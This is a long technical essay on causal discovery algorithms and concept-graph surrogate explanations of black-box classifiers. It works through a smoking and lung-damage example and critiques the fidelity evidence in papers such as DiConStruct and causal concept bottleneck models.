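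These graphs are Markov equivalent, which means they imply the same conditional independences. Two loop-free graphs without hidden variables are equivalent exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders of the kind in step 3. PC returns the whole class as one graph, leaving a line undirected if its direction differs between graphs in the class. The free constraint removes the graph in which Ŷ causes D, which leaves S — D → Ŷ. This constraint orients every line that touches Ŷ but can't orient the line between smoking and damage.

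Adding another concept can settle the direction of the arrow between smoking, S, and lung damage, D. Suppose the file also records exposure to dust at work, A, which harms the lungs and is unrelated to smoking. Among patients with equally bad lungs, those who never smoked are more likely to have breathed dust, so S and A are dependent given D. Since they are otherwise independent, PC draws S → D ← A. The model in which damage causes smoking can't produce this pattern, so it is ruled out.

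PC assumes causal sufficiency, which omitted concepts routinely violate. The FCI algorithm drops that assumption. It starts with the same deletions, runs additional tests that hidden variables make necessary, and puts a circle on any end of a line that it can't determine. The result, a partial ancestral graph (PAG), has these marks between a concept C and the output:

- C → Ŷ: the concept causes the output, possibly through other variables.
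- C ↔ Ŷ: the two share an unmeasured cause, and the concept does not cause the output.
- C ∘→ Ŷ: the concept causes the output, or the two share an unmeasured cause, or both.

With smoking, damage and the score alone, FCI and the free constraint give S ∘–∘ D ∘→ Ŷ. Damage is only a possible cause of the score, since f might instead use something that shares a hidden cause with damage. Adding dust exposure turns this into a definite D → Ŷ. If D and Ŷ only shared a hidden cause, D would be a collider between smoking and the score, and those two would be dependent given D. In the data, they are independent given D. Recording a concept's causes can therefore help even when the black box doesn't use them.

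### What FCI found in shapes, birds and X-rays

The simulated shapes that Sani and colleagues used show how the double-headed arrow arises. Let U₁ and U₂ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each shape is present with the following probability:

- horizontal bar (H): U₁
- vertical bar (V): 1 − U₁
- circle (C): U₂
- rectangle (R): expit(0.75H + 0.5C)

The response is "yes" with probability expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C). The researchers ran FCI on H, V, R and the trained network's output Ŷ, leaving out circles (C).

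If the network has learnt the rule, horizontal bars (H) are independent of the output (Ŷ) given vertical bars (V), and vertical bars are independent of rectangles (R) given horizontal bars. Deleting the H–Ŷ and V–R lines leaves a square, H–V–Ŷ–R–H. R was not in the set that made H and Ŷ independent, so the lines from H and Ŷ both get an arrowhead at R. Ŷ was not in the set that made V and R independent, so the lines from V and R both get an arrowhead at Ŷ. The line between R and Ŷ therefore has an arrowhead at each end. The line between V and Ŷ has one only at Ŷ, so vertical bars come out as a possible cause of the output.

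The paper describes horizontal bars as independent of the response even without conditioning. Its equations imply otherwise, as the 69 and 81 per cent rates showed, but FCI deletes the line between them either way. The simulation is a favourable case for FCI because it has four yes-or-no variables, thousands of images and a true graph that fits the algorithm's assumptions.

The bird experiment is closer to real use. Sani and colleagues used a public collection of 11,788 photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They grouped the species into nine classes and kept 3,538 images after balancing them. The classifier reached 86.57 per cent accuracy on 529 test images. They then merged the attributes into 26, drew 50 bootstrap samples (random resamples with replacement), and ran FCI on each one. They defined an edge's stability as the share of these runs in which the attribute had either → or ∘→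 into Ŷ.

Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were among the most stable attributes. Sani and colleagues had less confidence in the others, though they named throat colour as a possible cause. They also tried LIME and SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the inputs. Both highlighted regions of the bird, but wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't distinguish them.

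The stability score counts → and ∘→ alike, even though ∘→ is compatible with the concept having no effect. A concept could therefore score 100 per cent because, in every resample, FCI fails to rule out confounding.

The X-ray experiment used 239 images, 120 with pneumonia and 119 controls, and took seven findings from radiologists' reports. The network classified about 75 per cent of the test images correctly, but there were only 50 of them, so the sampling error is around six percentage points. Across 100 bootstrap samples, the stable possible causes were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Their edges were sometimes → and sometimes ∘→.

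Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia, but the sampling could explain much of it. They chose the controls from scans with "no findings" in their reports, and took the seven labels from the same kind of report. A control should therefore have a 0 on every label, so any 1 marks a pneumonia patient. A network that detected pneumonia from an unrelated cue, such as a mark from the scanner, would still produce outputs that correlate with the more common findings. PAGs have additional edge types for this sort of selection bias, which seem relevant here, although Sani and colleagues set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

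The paper describes its interpretation of the results as subjective and made without expertise in birds or lungs. It also notes that a fixed list of annotations omits factors such as lighting and scanner settings. There is no true graph to check the results against. A missing arrow is weak evidence, because FCI deletes a line whenever a test fails to detect dependence, and tests on only 239 images can miss real dependences.

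### When concepts determine one another

Independence tests can reveal arrows only under faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow. A black box can be designed in a way that violates this assumption.

Suppose a hospital wants a score for damage beyond what smoking would predict, and uses Ŷ = D − 0.8S. In the patient data this equals U, so the score is independent of smoking. PC therefore deletes the line between them, even though raising the smoking entry by one unit and leaving the scan alone lowers the score by 0.8. Because S and Ŷ are independent without conditioning on D, D also looks like a collider, and FCI with the free constraint returns D ↔ Ŷ. That graph implies that damage doesn't affect the score, but raising damage by one unit with smoking fixed raises the score by one. An ordinary regression of the score on both concepts recovers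 the weights −0.8 and 1 exactly.

Determinism is the other common violation. In the running example Ŷ = D, so smoking S and damage D are independent given the score Ŷ. PC then deletes the line between smoking and damage as well as the one between smoking and the score. This leaves smoking connected to nothing, despite its correlation of 0.8 with both. The remedy is to avoid conditioning on Ŷ when testing a pair of concepts. This is safe because a variable that causes neither of two concepts is never needed to separate them. The problem matters more as concept sets improve, because a complete set, which Moreira and colleagues require, makes Ŷ an exact function of the concepts.

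No such fix exists for two concepts that determine each other. Suppose the annotators record damage both as a share of lung area and in square centimetres, on scans of one standard size. Once either measurement is known, the other adds no information about the score. The search therefore deletes both arrows, and the graph shows no concept causing the score. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of this problem, because it takes a lot of data to determine which of them the output depends on.

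Sani and colleagues assume that no concept is deterministically related to another, and conclude that people may have to select the features by hand. Their bird data needed such selection because some of the 312 original attributes determine others. For example, a bird with a striped back can't also have a solid one, so the first label determines the second. Merging the back patterns into a single attribute removed that dependence, although the reasons they give for merging are computational and statistical efficiency.

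### Using the shape of the noise

S → D and D → S fit equally well only because the noise is Gaussian. Suppose instead that S is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 and U is uniform between −1.04 and 1.04, which keeps the variances and the correlation the same. With the correct arrow, S → D, the residual D − 0.8S is U, and it ranges from −1.04 to 1.04 at every level of smoking.

The reversed residual, S − 0.8D, is uncorrelated with damage but not independent of it, because its spread depends on damage. Among patients with average damage, it ranges from −1.30 to 1.30. At the maximum possible damage, 2.42, it can only be −0.21, because a patient reaches that level only with the highest values of both S and U. Only the true direction leaves an independent residual. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem generalizes this result by showing that two weighted sums of independent sources can be independent of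 each other only if every source that appears in both is Gaussian.

Shimizu and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in 2006 with LiNGAM, the "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model". Their later version, DirectLiNGAM, regresses every other variable on each candidate and picks the candidate most nearly independent of the residuals. That variable goes first in the causal order. The algorithm subtracts its contribution from the remaining variables, repeats the search among them, and then estimates the weights by regression in the order it found. The output is a single graph with a weight on every arrow, where PC would return a class of graphs, but the builder has to assume linear equations, at most one Gaussian noise term, no loops and no hidden common causes.

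Additive noise models allow curved relationships, D = g(S) + U. The builder fits a flexible curve in each direction and keeps the direction whose residual is independent of the supposed cause. If g is curved, this usually works even with Gaussian noise. If both directions pass, or neither does, the method gives no answer. Neither will pass if, for instance, damage varies more among heavy smokers than among light ones, because the noise is then no longer purely additive.

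LiNGAM and additive noise models both need concepts measured on a numerical scale. Most concept annotations are yes-or-no labels, which don't show the distribution that these methods rely on.

### Optimising a score

Other methods give each candidate graph a score for fit and simplicity and search for the best one. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) adds arrows while the score improves, then removes arrows while that improves it further, and returns a Markov equivalence class as PC does. NO TEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, avoids stepping through graphs one at a time. It puts all possible arrow weights into a matrix W and minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, subject to

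tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables and W∘W squares each entry of W. The left-hand side is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. With two variables and weights a for S → D and b for D → S, it equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because this expression is smooth, ordinary numerical optimisation can handle it. Small weights are then set to zero, and the output is one weighted graph.

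The two directions tie again for the smoking data. Leaving aside the penalty, the total error for S → D is the variance of S plus the variance of U, or 1.36, and the total for D → S is the same. If the clinic records damage in units twice as large, every damage value halves. The totals become 1.09 for S → D and 0.61 for D → S, so the method selects the reversed arrow. Doubling the original damage values gives totals of 2.44 and 4.36, and the method selects the correct arrow. Squared error reliably identifies the true graph when all the noise terms have the same variance, a condition that depends on the units of measurement. A builder who uses NO TEARS should rerun it with rescaled concepts and distrust any arrow that flips.

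The table compares what each source returns for the Gaussian smoking data when the builder also imposes the free constraint and keeps Ŷ out of the conditioning sets for concept pairs. Each method assumes the graph has no loops.

| Source of the graph | Main assumptions | Result for smoking, damage and score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Knows how the concepts affect one another | S → D, with little to say about Ŷ |
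| PC | Faithfulness, no hidden common causes | S — D → Ŷ |
| FCI | Faithfulness | S ∘–∘ D ∘→ Ŷ |
| LiNGAM | Linear equations, non-Gaussian noise, no hidden common causes | S and D tie; S → D → Ŷ if the noise is uniform |
| Additive noise model | Noise adds to the effect, no hidden common causes | S and D tie; S → D if the relationship is curved |
| NO TEARS | Linear equations, equal noise variances, no hidden common causes | Direction between S and D follows the units |

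### Learning the concepts and the graph together

All these methods start from annotated concepts. Annotation is expensive, so a builder may have thousands of detailed records but concept labels for only a few. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) addresses this situation with Abs-LiNGAM, which learns a small abstract model, a large detailed model and the map between them.

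The method first uses least squares on the few paired records to fit each abstract variable as a weighted sum of detailed ones. It then applies these weights to the large data set to compute abstract values for every record, and runs DirectLiNGAM on those values. Where the resulting abstract graph has no path from one variable to another, the method forbids the corresponding paths between detailed variables. This leaves fewer detailed graphs to search in a final run of DirectLiNGAM.

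In simulations with five abstract variables and 25 to 50 detailed ones, Abs-LiNGAM recovered the detailed graph about as well as DirectLiNGAM alone once the number of paired records approached the number of detailed variables. It was also much faster. With too few pairs, it estimated the map incorrectly and ruled out paths that existed.

Both models and the map between them must be linear, the noise must be non-Gaussian, and there can be no hidden common causes or cancelling paths. Massidda and colleagues also prove that the abstract variables must draw on separate sets of detailed variables, so a unit that helped encode both smoking and damage would rule out such an abstraction. Each detailed variable must also affect other concepts in proportion to its weight within its own concept. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition because HDL and LDL have opposing effects.

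Determinism is again a problem when Abs-LiNGAM is applied inside a neural network. The method assumes that every detailed variable has its own noise term, but a unit in an ordinary trained network is an exact function of the layer before it. The method's guarantees therefore don't apply there, even though explaining neural networks is one of the paper's motivations.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) takes its concepts from inside an image generator. It extracts features with sparse autoencoders (networks that represent internal activity using a few active features at a time), names them afterwards, and runs causal discovery across several levels of detail. The arrows run from features such as "ear" and "mouth" to "cat face". They describe the generator's internal structure, unlike arrows in a graph over annotated inputs.

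### Arrows from language models

Language models have become a cheap substitute for the expert. The usual approach is to give a model the variables' names and descriptions and ask which causes which. *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?* (2025) points out that the answers depend on the quality of those descriptions and can be inconsistent or biased towards particular domains. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the more basic objection that language models learn to predict text, whereas causal discovery is supposed to supply evidence, and its conclusions are valuable only if people know which data and assumptions support them.

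Some methods rely almost entirely on the model. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* asks it to list 30 to 100 yes-or-no concepts, each after the concepts it depends on. This order fixes the direction of the arrows.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The system predicts through a graph of concepts instead of imitating an existing black box. GES finds the equivalence class from data, and a language model with access to a document collection then orients or deletes each undirected line. Each question is put to the language model ten times, and the system uses the most frequent answer.

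On benchmark networks with known graphs, this cut the number of wrong edges from 17 to 7 for Sachs (17 arrows) and from 3 to 1 for Asia (8 arrows). It helped less on the larger networks, cutting wrong edges from 13 to 10 for Alarm and leaving the count at 22 for Hailfinder. Sachs and Asia are standard examples in the literature, so the model or its documents may have contained the answers.

An experiment with coloured digits shows why this kind of help is risky in distillation. The researchers made every odd digit green in the training images. GES found the link between colour and parity, and the language model deleted it, correctly, since colour doesn't make a number odd. But all the trained systems, including the researchers' own, had learnt the colour shortcut from the images. For someone auditing a black box trained on those digits, the deleted link would be the most important one in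 the graph. Knowledge of the world can help orient arrows between concepts, but it shouldn't be used to delete an arrow into Ŷ.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) aims to explain a language model's own inference. The model classifies a set of texts, proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and annotates each text with them. It then rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time, which fills in combinations missing from the original data. A discovery algorithm that permits loops builds the graph from the enlarged data, with Ŷ as the only variable that has no outgoing arrows.

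The rewriting step also affects the result, because the procedure rejects any rewrite that changes more than one or two concepts besides the target. When one concept really does influence several others, this filter discards the rewrites that show the influence the arrows should represent.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have no true graph to compare theirs with, so they test whether a variable's direct causes in their graph predict it better than sets of concepts that omit at least one of those causes. On average, the direct causes predict better for all three language models and all three tasks. When Gemini-2-Flash performs a disease-diagnosis task, the direct causes predict its output with 67 per cent accuracy, against an average of 61 per cent for the alternative sets. When Qwen3-14B judges which of two answers is better, the figures are 64 and 62 per cent.

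This test can't detect a reversed arrow between concepts. In the smoking data, damage predicts smoking exactly as well as smoking predicts damage, so a graph with D → S would pass. According to the paper, its checks cover only direct causes, not longer chains, and mistakes can spread because the same model annotates, rewrites and judges the texts.

A builder who can query the black box has less need to infer the arrows into Ŷ from correlations. Using only queries, *OCCAM* (2026) removes individual concepts from images and records how a classifier's scores change. This avoids the problem of Markov equivalence for those arrows, but it doesn't help determine the direction of the arrow between smoking and damage.

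## Fitting the surrogate and reading its fidelity

Once the builder has chosen a graph, they fit a surrogate that follows it. A close match between the surrogate and the black box may not mean that the graph is right. Moreira and colleagues provide a good test of this, because they fitted their method, DiConStruct, to the same black boxes using four different graphs, including one with no arrows between concepts.

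### How DiConStruct computes a score

DiConStruct takes the graph as given, and training sets everything else.

For each case, the network that supplies the noise terms returns one value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The surrogate then works through the graph, starting with the concepts that have no causes, and computes a probability for each concept k:

logit(ĉₖ) = bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ · logit(ĉⱼ).

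uₖ is the noise value, bₖ is a constant, and wⱼₖ is the strength of the arrow from concept j to concept k. The sum runs over the direct causes of k. The function logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability into log-odds, which are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The equation for the score has the same form but no noise term.

Suppose a payment has a 0.9 probability of "suspicious device" and a 0.2 probability of "good customer history". Only these two concepts have arrows into the fraud score, with invented strengths of 0.5 and −0.6, and the constant is −1.5. The concepts' log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, so the log-odds of the score are −1.5 + 1.10 + 0.83 = 0.43, which gives a score of about 0.61.

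Training minimises three penalties at once:

L = L_D + β·L_C + γ·L_E.

The distillation loss L_D grows as the surrogate's score moves away from the black box's, and the concept loss L_C grows as the concept probabilities move away from the annotations. L_E is the discriminator's estimate of how strongly the noise values depend on one another, and it affects only the network that produces those values. The builder chooses β and γ, the weights on L_C and L_E.

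The global variant gives each arrow one strength for all cases. The local variant uses additional neural networks to compute the strengths separately for each case, from the noise values and the black box's score for that case.

### Four graphs with nearly the same fidelity

The bird classifier decides whether a photograph shows a warbler. To describe the birds, Moreira and colleagues chose the seven concepts that correlated most strongly with the classifier's score, such as bill shape and back colour. For the fraud task, they used six concepts and two black boxes, a neural network and a set of decision trees built with LightGBM. They trained the explainers on 460,000 payments about which the fraud detection system was especially uncertain.

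Three of the graphs came from PC, NO TEARS and ICA-LiNGAM, the original version of LiNGAM. In the fourth, every concept has an arrow into the score and no concept affects another. The researchers combined these graphs with the global and local variants, each with and without the independence penalty, for all three black boxes, which gave 48 settings. They trained 2,400 explainers, using 50 random configurations in each setting.

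The table shows results, in per cent, on the bird test set without the independence penalty. An attribution here is the change in the surrogate's score when a concept is set to "present". The spread is the variance of that change across cases, averaged over the concepts.

| Graph | Fidelity, global | Fidelity, local | Attribution spread, global | Attribution spread, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO TEARS | 94.3 | 98.7 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
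| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9 | 98.8 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| No arrows between concepts | 93.8 | 98.6 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| PC | 92.8 | 98.4 | 3.6 | 20.2 |

Fidelity hardly differs between the graphs. The graph with no arrows between concepts scores higher than PC's graph in both variants. Moreira and colleagues estimated how much the results depend on chance in the configuration search by repeatedly drawing 20 of the 50 explainers and keeping the best. The standard deviations are between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points, about as large as most of the gaps in the table.

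The fraud results look similar. For the neural network, fidelity ranges from 96.1 to 96.6 per cent in the global variant and from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent in the local one. For LightGBM, the ranges are 92.0 to 92.5 and 99.4 to 99.5 per cent. In the global variant, PC's graph gives the lowest fidelity for the birds and the fraud network but the highest for LightGBM, so no graph is consistently best.

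A fidelity of 94 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds. Warblers make up 12.6 per cent of the bird photographs. If the classifier's scores average about the same, a surrogate that returned zero for every photograph would have a mean absolute error of about 0.126 and a fidelity of 87 per cent. The global explainers have about half that error. Anyone who reports fidelity as one minus the mean absolute error should also report the fidelity of a constant answer.

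### Why arrows between concepts leave the fit unchanged

The near-tie between graphs follows from the equations. If a surrogate has an arrow from smoking to damage, its damage prediction is the sum of smoking's contribution and a noise value. If we delete the arrow, the noise network can learn to output the whole sum, because it receives the entire input. The damage prediction and the score then stay the same.

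The same replacement works for every arrow between concepts in the global variant, so the graph without such arrows can match any other graph's fidelity exactly if the noise network is flexible enough. Omitting arrows into the score, however, can lower fidelity. If only smoking has an arrow into the score, and the smoking node holds the recorded value, the surrogate cannot explain 36 per cent of the score's variance.

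Removing an arrow between concepts changes the dependence between the noise terms. In the running example, the graph S → D → Ŷ has independent noise terms S and U. Without the arrow from S to D, the noise terms are S and D, which have a correlation of 0.8. Both surrogates reproduce the score perfectly, so only the independence penalty, L_E, could reveal the missing arrow.

Adding that penalty changed fidelity by at most 0.8 percentage points in either direction across the 24 comparisons on test data (three black boxes, four graphs and two variants). If the explainers did achieve independence, it is good news that they lost so little fidelity.

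The noise values most likely remained dependent despite the penalty. In the graph with no arrows between concepts, each concept prediction depends only on its own noise value, so independent noise values would make the predictions independent too. But the bird concepts include a black nape, a black back and black as the primary colour, which presumably go together in real birds, so making these predictions independent should have reduced their accuracy. Instead, average concept accuracy for this graph was 75.7 per cent without the penalty and 75.9 per cent with it.

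The published tables can't settle the matter because they include fidelity, concept accuracy and attribution spread but no measure of the remaining dependence. Moreira and colleagues also selected the best explainers by the sum of fidelity and concept accuracy, which does not penalise a run whose discriminator learnt nothing.

For people who draw the graph by hand, Moreira and colleagues recommend stopping when fidelity is close to 100 per cent, concept accuracy matches that of a separate model, and the noise terms are independent. They suggest that low fidelity together with low concept accuracy may mean the graph is fundamentally wrong. This makes sense if arrows into the score are missing. For arrows between concepts, only the independence condition is informative, and it would still hold if the arrow between smoking and damage were reversed.

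### A surrogate that receives the answer

The local variant has higher fidelity because it receives the score it has to reproduce. Moreira and colleagues say they included the black box's score to improve fidelity. They treated its use as an option in the configuration search and found that the explainers with access to it formed a separate cluster at the top.

A comparison with ordinary distillation shows how much the score helps. The researchers trained plain neural networks to imitate each black box without concepts or a graph, and these reached 96.3 per cent fidelity on the birds and 90.8 per cent on LightGBM. The local explainers reached about 98.6 and 99.4 per cent, even though they have to route their predictions through a handful of concepts. A restricted model wouldn't normally beat an unrestricted one by that margin.

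Suppose the builder gives the smoking model a wrong graph with a single arrow, S → Ŷ. The arrow's strength may vary by patient and depend on the black box's score, Ŷ, so training can set it to Ŷ/S whenever S isn't zero. Two patients with S = 1 and scores of 1.1 and 0.4 then get strengths of 1.1 and 0.4. Fidelity is perfect, yet the black box doesn't use smoking at all. If we set smoking to zero for the first patient and keep the strength at 1.1, the surrogate predicts that the score will fall to zero. Editing the smoking entry in the patient's real file would leave the black box's score at 1.1.

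When the surrogate uses the score it is meant to explain, high fidelity is no longer evidence for the explanation, because a division of the score among the wrong concepts can also add up to the right total. Using the score can still be defended, since the surrogate's job is to explain a score the builder already has.

The attributions in the table suggest that this freedom matters. In the global variant, their spread is between 3.6 and 4.4 per cent for all four graphs. In the local variant, it ranges from 7.6 per cent with ICA-LiNGAM's graph to 20.2 per cent with PC's, at almost identical fidelity. An auditor would therefore see quite different explanations depending on the graph. The pattern is weaker for the fraud network, where the local spread is between 30.6 and 33.8 per cent. (Similar spreads don't imply similar explanations, because two surrogates can vary by the same amount and still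 credit different concepts.)

Explainers that use the same graph can still produce very different attributions. Moreira and colleagues plot two explainers for the fraud network that both perform well and both use the graph without arrows between concepts. This time the intervention sets a concept to "absent". In one explainer, each concept's attributions cluster around a single value, with a spread of 0.04. In the other, they range from −1 to 1, with a spread of 0.23. The researchers treat a larger spread as a sign that an explainer responds to individual cases, but it could equally be a sign of error. In the smoking model, for example, the correct attribution for the smoking entry is zero for every patient, so any spread would be a mistake.

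Someone could also exploit this freedom deliberately. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) proposes neural networks for estimating effects in a graph the user supplies, and warns that malicious actors might use wrong graphs to hide bias in their algorithms. A lender could leave out the arrow from an applicant's sex to the loan decision, fit a local surrogate and truthfully report 99 per cent fidelity.

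A stricter definition of fidelity removes some of these loopholes. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) requires an explanation of a single input to match the network on every masked version of that input. An input with n parts to mask has 2ⁿ such versions. For a patient's file with two parts, the surrogate would have to match the network's score with both parts present, with only the smoking history, with only the scan and with neither. The surrogate that relied on smoking alone would fail if masking the smoking history left the network's score unchanged.

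Even this standard doesn't identify one true structure. The paper's "concepts" are sets of input parts that act together, and its theorem guarantees that a matching graph exists for any input. Such a graph may have up to 2ⁿ sets, one for each output it has to match, and they may not correspond to ideas a person would recognise.

### What the concept nodes contain

The nodes in a fitted DiConStruct graph are the surrogate's concept predictions, which can differ from the annotators' labels. On the bird data, the surrogates' predictions match the labels about 75 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common answer for each concept would match them about 66 per cent of the time, judging by how often each concept occurs.

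The fraud concepts are harder to defend. The explainers' accuracy is about 82.5 per cent, and answering "absent" for all six concepts would score about 82 per cent. Accuracy is a harsh measure for rare concepts, so the predictions are not necessarily worthless. A separate network trained only to predict the concepts ranked payments with a concept above payments without it about 78 per cent of the time. Still, even when the arrow from "Suspicious Device" is strong, the node is a rough estimate of what a fraud analyst would have written.

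The labels behind these estimates are mostly predictions. Analysts annotated 2,643 payments by hand, and random forests trained on 1,934 of them then labelled the rest of the data. This saved a lot of work, but it adds another source of error between the analysts' concepts and the nodes.

Because the nodes hold probabilities, they can also carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the black box uses image contrast, which no one recorded. The surrogate could assign a damage probability of 0.73 to a high-contrast scan and 0.71 to a low-contrast one, then recover the contrast from the difference. This would raise fidelity and make an incomplete list of concepts look complete. Moreira and colleagues expect their causal structure to reduce leakage but haven't measured it, and they propose comparing their results with a version that uses only yes-or-no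 concepts.

The method is also limited to binary concepts and binary outputs. The paper suggests adding latent concepts to cover what an incomplete concept set misses. It counts the surrogate's copying of the black box's biases as an advantage, because the surrogate is meant to reveal them.

### The case for distillation

The best argument for DiConStruct is that it does not change the black box. A common alternative is the concept bottleneck model, a predictor that first estimates the concepts and then computes its output from them. Moreira and colleagues trained such models on the same tasks and measured the share of true cases they caught while flagging 5 per cent of the others. This share fell from 79 per cent for the black box to 67 per cent on the bird data, and from 63 to 47 per cent on the fraud data. A surrogate avoids this loss, which a retailer would not accept for the sake of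 an explanation.

The method also takes little compute to run, because the trained surrogate produces the graph for a payment in a single pass. This matters when analysts review thousands of payments a day. Unlike a saliency map, which only highlights pixels, the method comes with explicit assumptions (complete concepts and independent noise) that critics can challenge.

The global variant uses the same weights for every case and doesn't need the black box's score to make a prediction, so it is a reasonable source of hypotheses about which concepts the black box uses. I would not rely much on its arrows between concepts unless the builder can support them with other evidence.

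### Building the graph into the predictor

Some researchers replace the black box rather than explain it, training a new model whose predictions pass through a graph. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Concept Graph Models* that surrogates are unreliable because matching behaviour doesn't guarantee matching structure, a point they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. As with LIME, this objection rules out reading a surrogate's graph as the black box's internal structure. The objection is weaker for claims about response structure, which depend on whether the two models also agree on edited inputs.

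De Felice and colleagues criticise DiConStruct on different grounds, pointing out that the surrogate may not match the original model's outputs and that a graph learned only from observational data is underdetermined. Both criticisms hold for the experiments, although the method itself can use a graph supplied by an expert.

Dominici and colleagues' system learns its graph during training. It keeps a copy of every variable, including the prediction target, in each of two layers. It then predicts each variable in one layer from the other variables' copies in the second. A weight matrix records which copies matter for which predictions. Training drops weights below a threshold and penalises cycles, and the result unfolds into an ordinary acyclic graph.

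This graph describes the new model's reasoning, not the world. Dominici and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. The arrow from cancer to smoking is biologically wrong but describes that model correctly. In their experiment on celebrity photographs, the system inferred "wearing lipstick" partly from "attractive", which helps explain how the system works but not why people wear lipstick.

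De Felice and colleagues want the graph to match the world as well. They call a model causally transparent if a user can understand the structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure agrees with the real mechanisms. Their system therefore starts from a graph of the domain and computes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes. Neural networks set the weights separately for each case, as in the local variant of DiConStruct, here using features of the raw input.

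That flexibility again makes predictive performance a poor test of the graph. De Felice and colleagues prove that their system can approximate any function of the input, whatever graph it uses. In the proof, they ignore all but one of a variable's causes and choose the weight on the remaining cause to produce the required output, much as the weight Ŷ/S did in the smoking example.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. On a car insurance benchmark, accuracy was 66.4 per cent with both the true graph and a learned graph that had 18 wrong edges. They rightly read this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that accuracy couldn't reveal the errors. In another test, they removed every concept except smoking from a lung disease benchmark. Accuracy at predicting breathlessness fell from 71.4 to 70.8 per cent, while the accuracy of a bottleneck model that had to rely on the concepts fell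 from 71.2 to 56.0 per cent. Most of the information was evidently reaching the prediction without passing through the concepts.

Dominici and colleagues' system has a similar bypass, because each variable also receives its own features from the raw input. Its accuracy on the celebrity photographs was 78.2 per cent with the graph it learned and 78.4 per cent with a graph from a separate discovery algorithm.

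The graph in such a model is correct by construction about how the concept nodes affect one another. If every path between two nodes is blocked, changing one cannot change the other. Both groups confirmed this by measuring effects of exactly zero after blocking, whereas ordinary bottleneck models usually retained a substantial effect. In De Felice and colleagues' hiring example, the node "attractive" affected the decision through the node "qualified", and fixing "qualified" removed that effect. But the network that sets the weights still takes the applicant's photograph as input, and changing a node doesn't change the photograph. The weights could still depend on how attractive the applicant looks, so a zero effect between nodes doesn't show that the decision is fair.

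De Felice and colleagues claim to approximate the results of the true equations well enough to predict interventions, and they state that they don't claim to identify the equations themselves. Their claim is about the new predictor and the domain it models. Papers on interpretable predictors still cite this approach, including *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026).

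None of this explains a black box that is already in use. On chest X-rays, De Felice and colleagues' system detected collapsed lungs with 80.5 per cent accuracy, and an ordinary neural network with 80.0 per cent. Despite their similar accuracy, the two would disagree on as many as 39.5 per cent of scans if they made their mistakes on different ones. A hospital that can replace its old model may prefer the one with the graph, but it can't use that graph to explain the old model's earlier predictions to patients.

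## Separating direct effects from effects that pass through other concepts

A hospital may want to know whether its risk model gives smokers higher scores because of smoking itself or only because their lungs are worse. In the first case, smoking has a direct effect on the score, meaning one that doesn't pass through another concept in the graph. In the second, the effect is mediated by lung damage. Regression will split almost any association into direct and mediated parts, but the split can be badly wrong even when the parts add up to the correct total.

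### Five effects

Let Ŷ(s) and D(s) be the score and the damage a patient would have under do(S=s), and let Ŷ(s, d) be the same patient's score under both do(S=s) and do(D=d). Each effect compares a reference level of smoking, s₀, with a new level, s₁.

The total effect lets everything downstream of smoking respond:

TE = E[Ŷ(s₁)] − E[Ŷ(s₀)].

The controlled direct effect fixes damage at one value d for every patient:

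CDE(d) = E[Ŷ(s₁, d)] − E[Ŷ(s₀, d)].

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, added two "natural" effects, in which damage differs between patients as it normally would:

NDE = E[Ŷ(s₁, D(s₀))] − E[Ŷ(s₀)],

NIE = E[Ŷ(s₀, D(s₁))] − E[Ŷ(s₀)].

The natural direct effect is the change in the score when smoking changes from s₀ to s₁ but each patient keeps the damage they would have had at s₀. The natural indirect effect is the change in the score when smoking stays at s₀ but each patient's damage changes to what it would have been at s₁. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed cannot remove only the arrow from smoking to the score.

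The interventional indirect effect replaces each patient's own damage with a random draw, written 𝒟(s), from the distribution of damage that similar patients would have under do(S=s):

IIE = E[Ŷ(s₁, 𝒟(s₁))] − E[Ŷ(s₁, 𝒟(s₀))].

As *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, natural effects depend on each individual's own mediator value, whereas interventional effects shift the whole distribution.

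The table gives the effects of raising smoking from 0 to 1 for three black boxes. Damage follows D = 0.8S + U in each case.

| Black box | Total | Controlled direct | Natural direct | Natural indirect | Interventional indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = D | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ŷ = D − 0.8S | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ŷ = S × D | 0.8 | d | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

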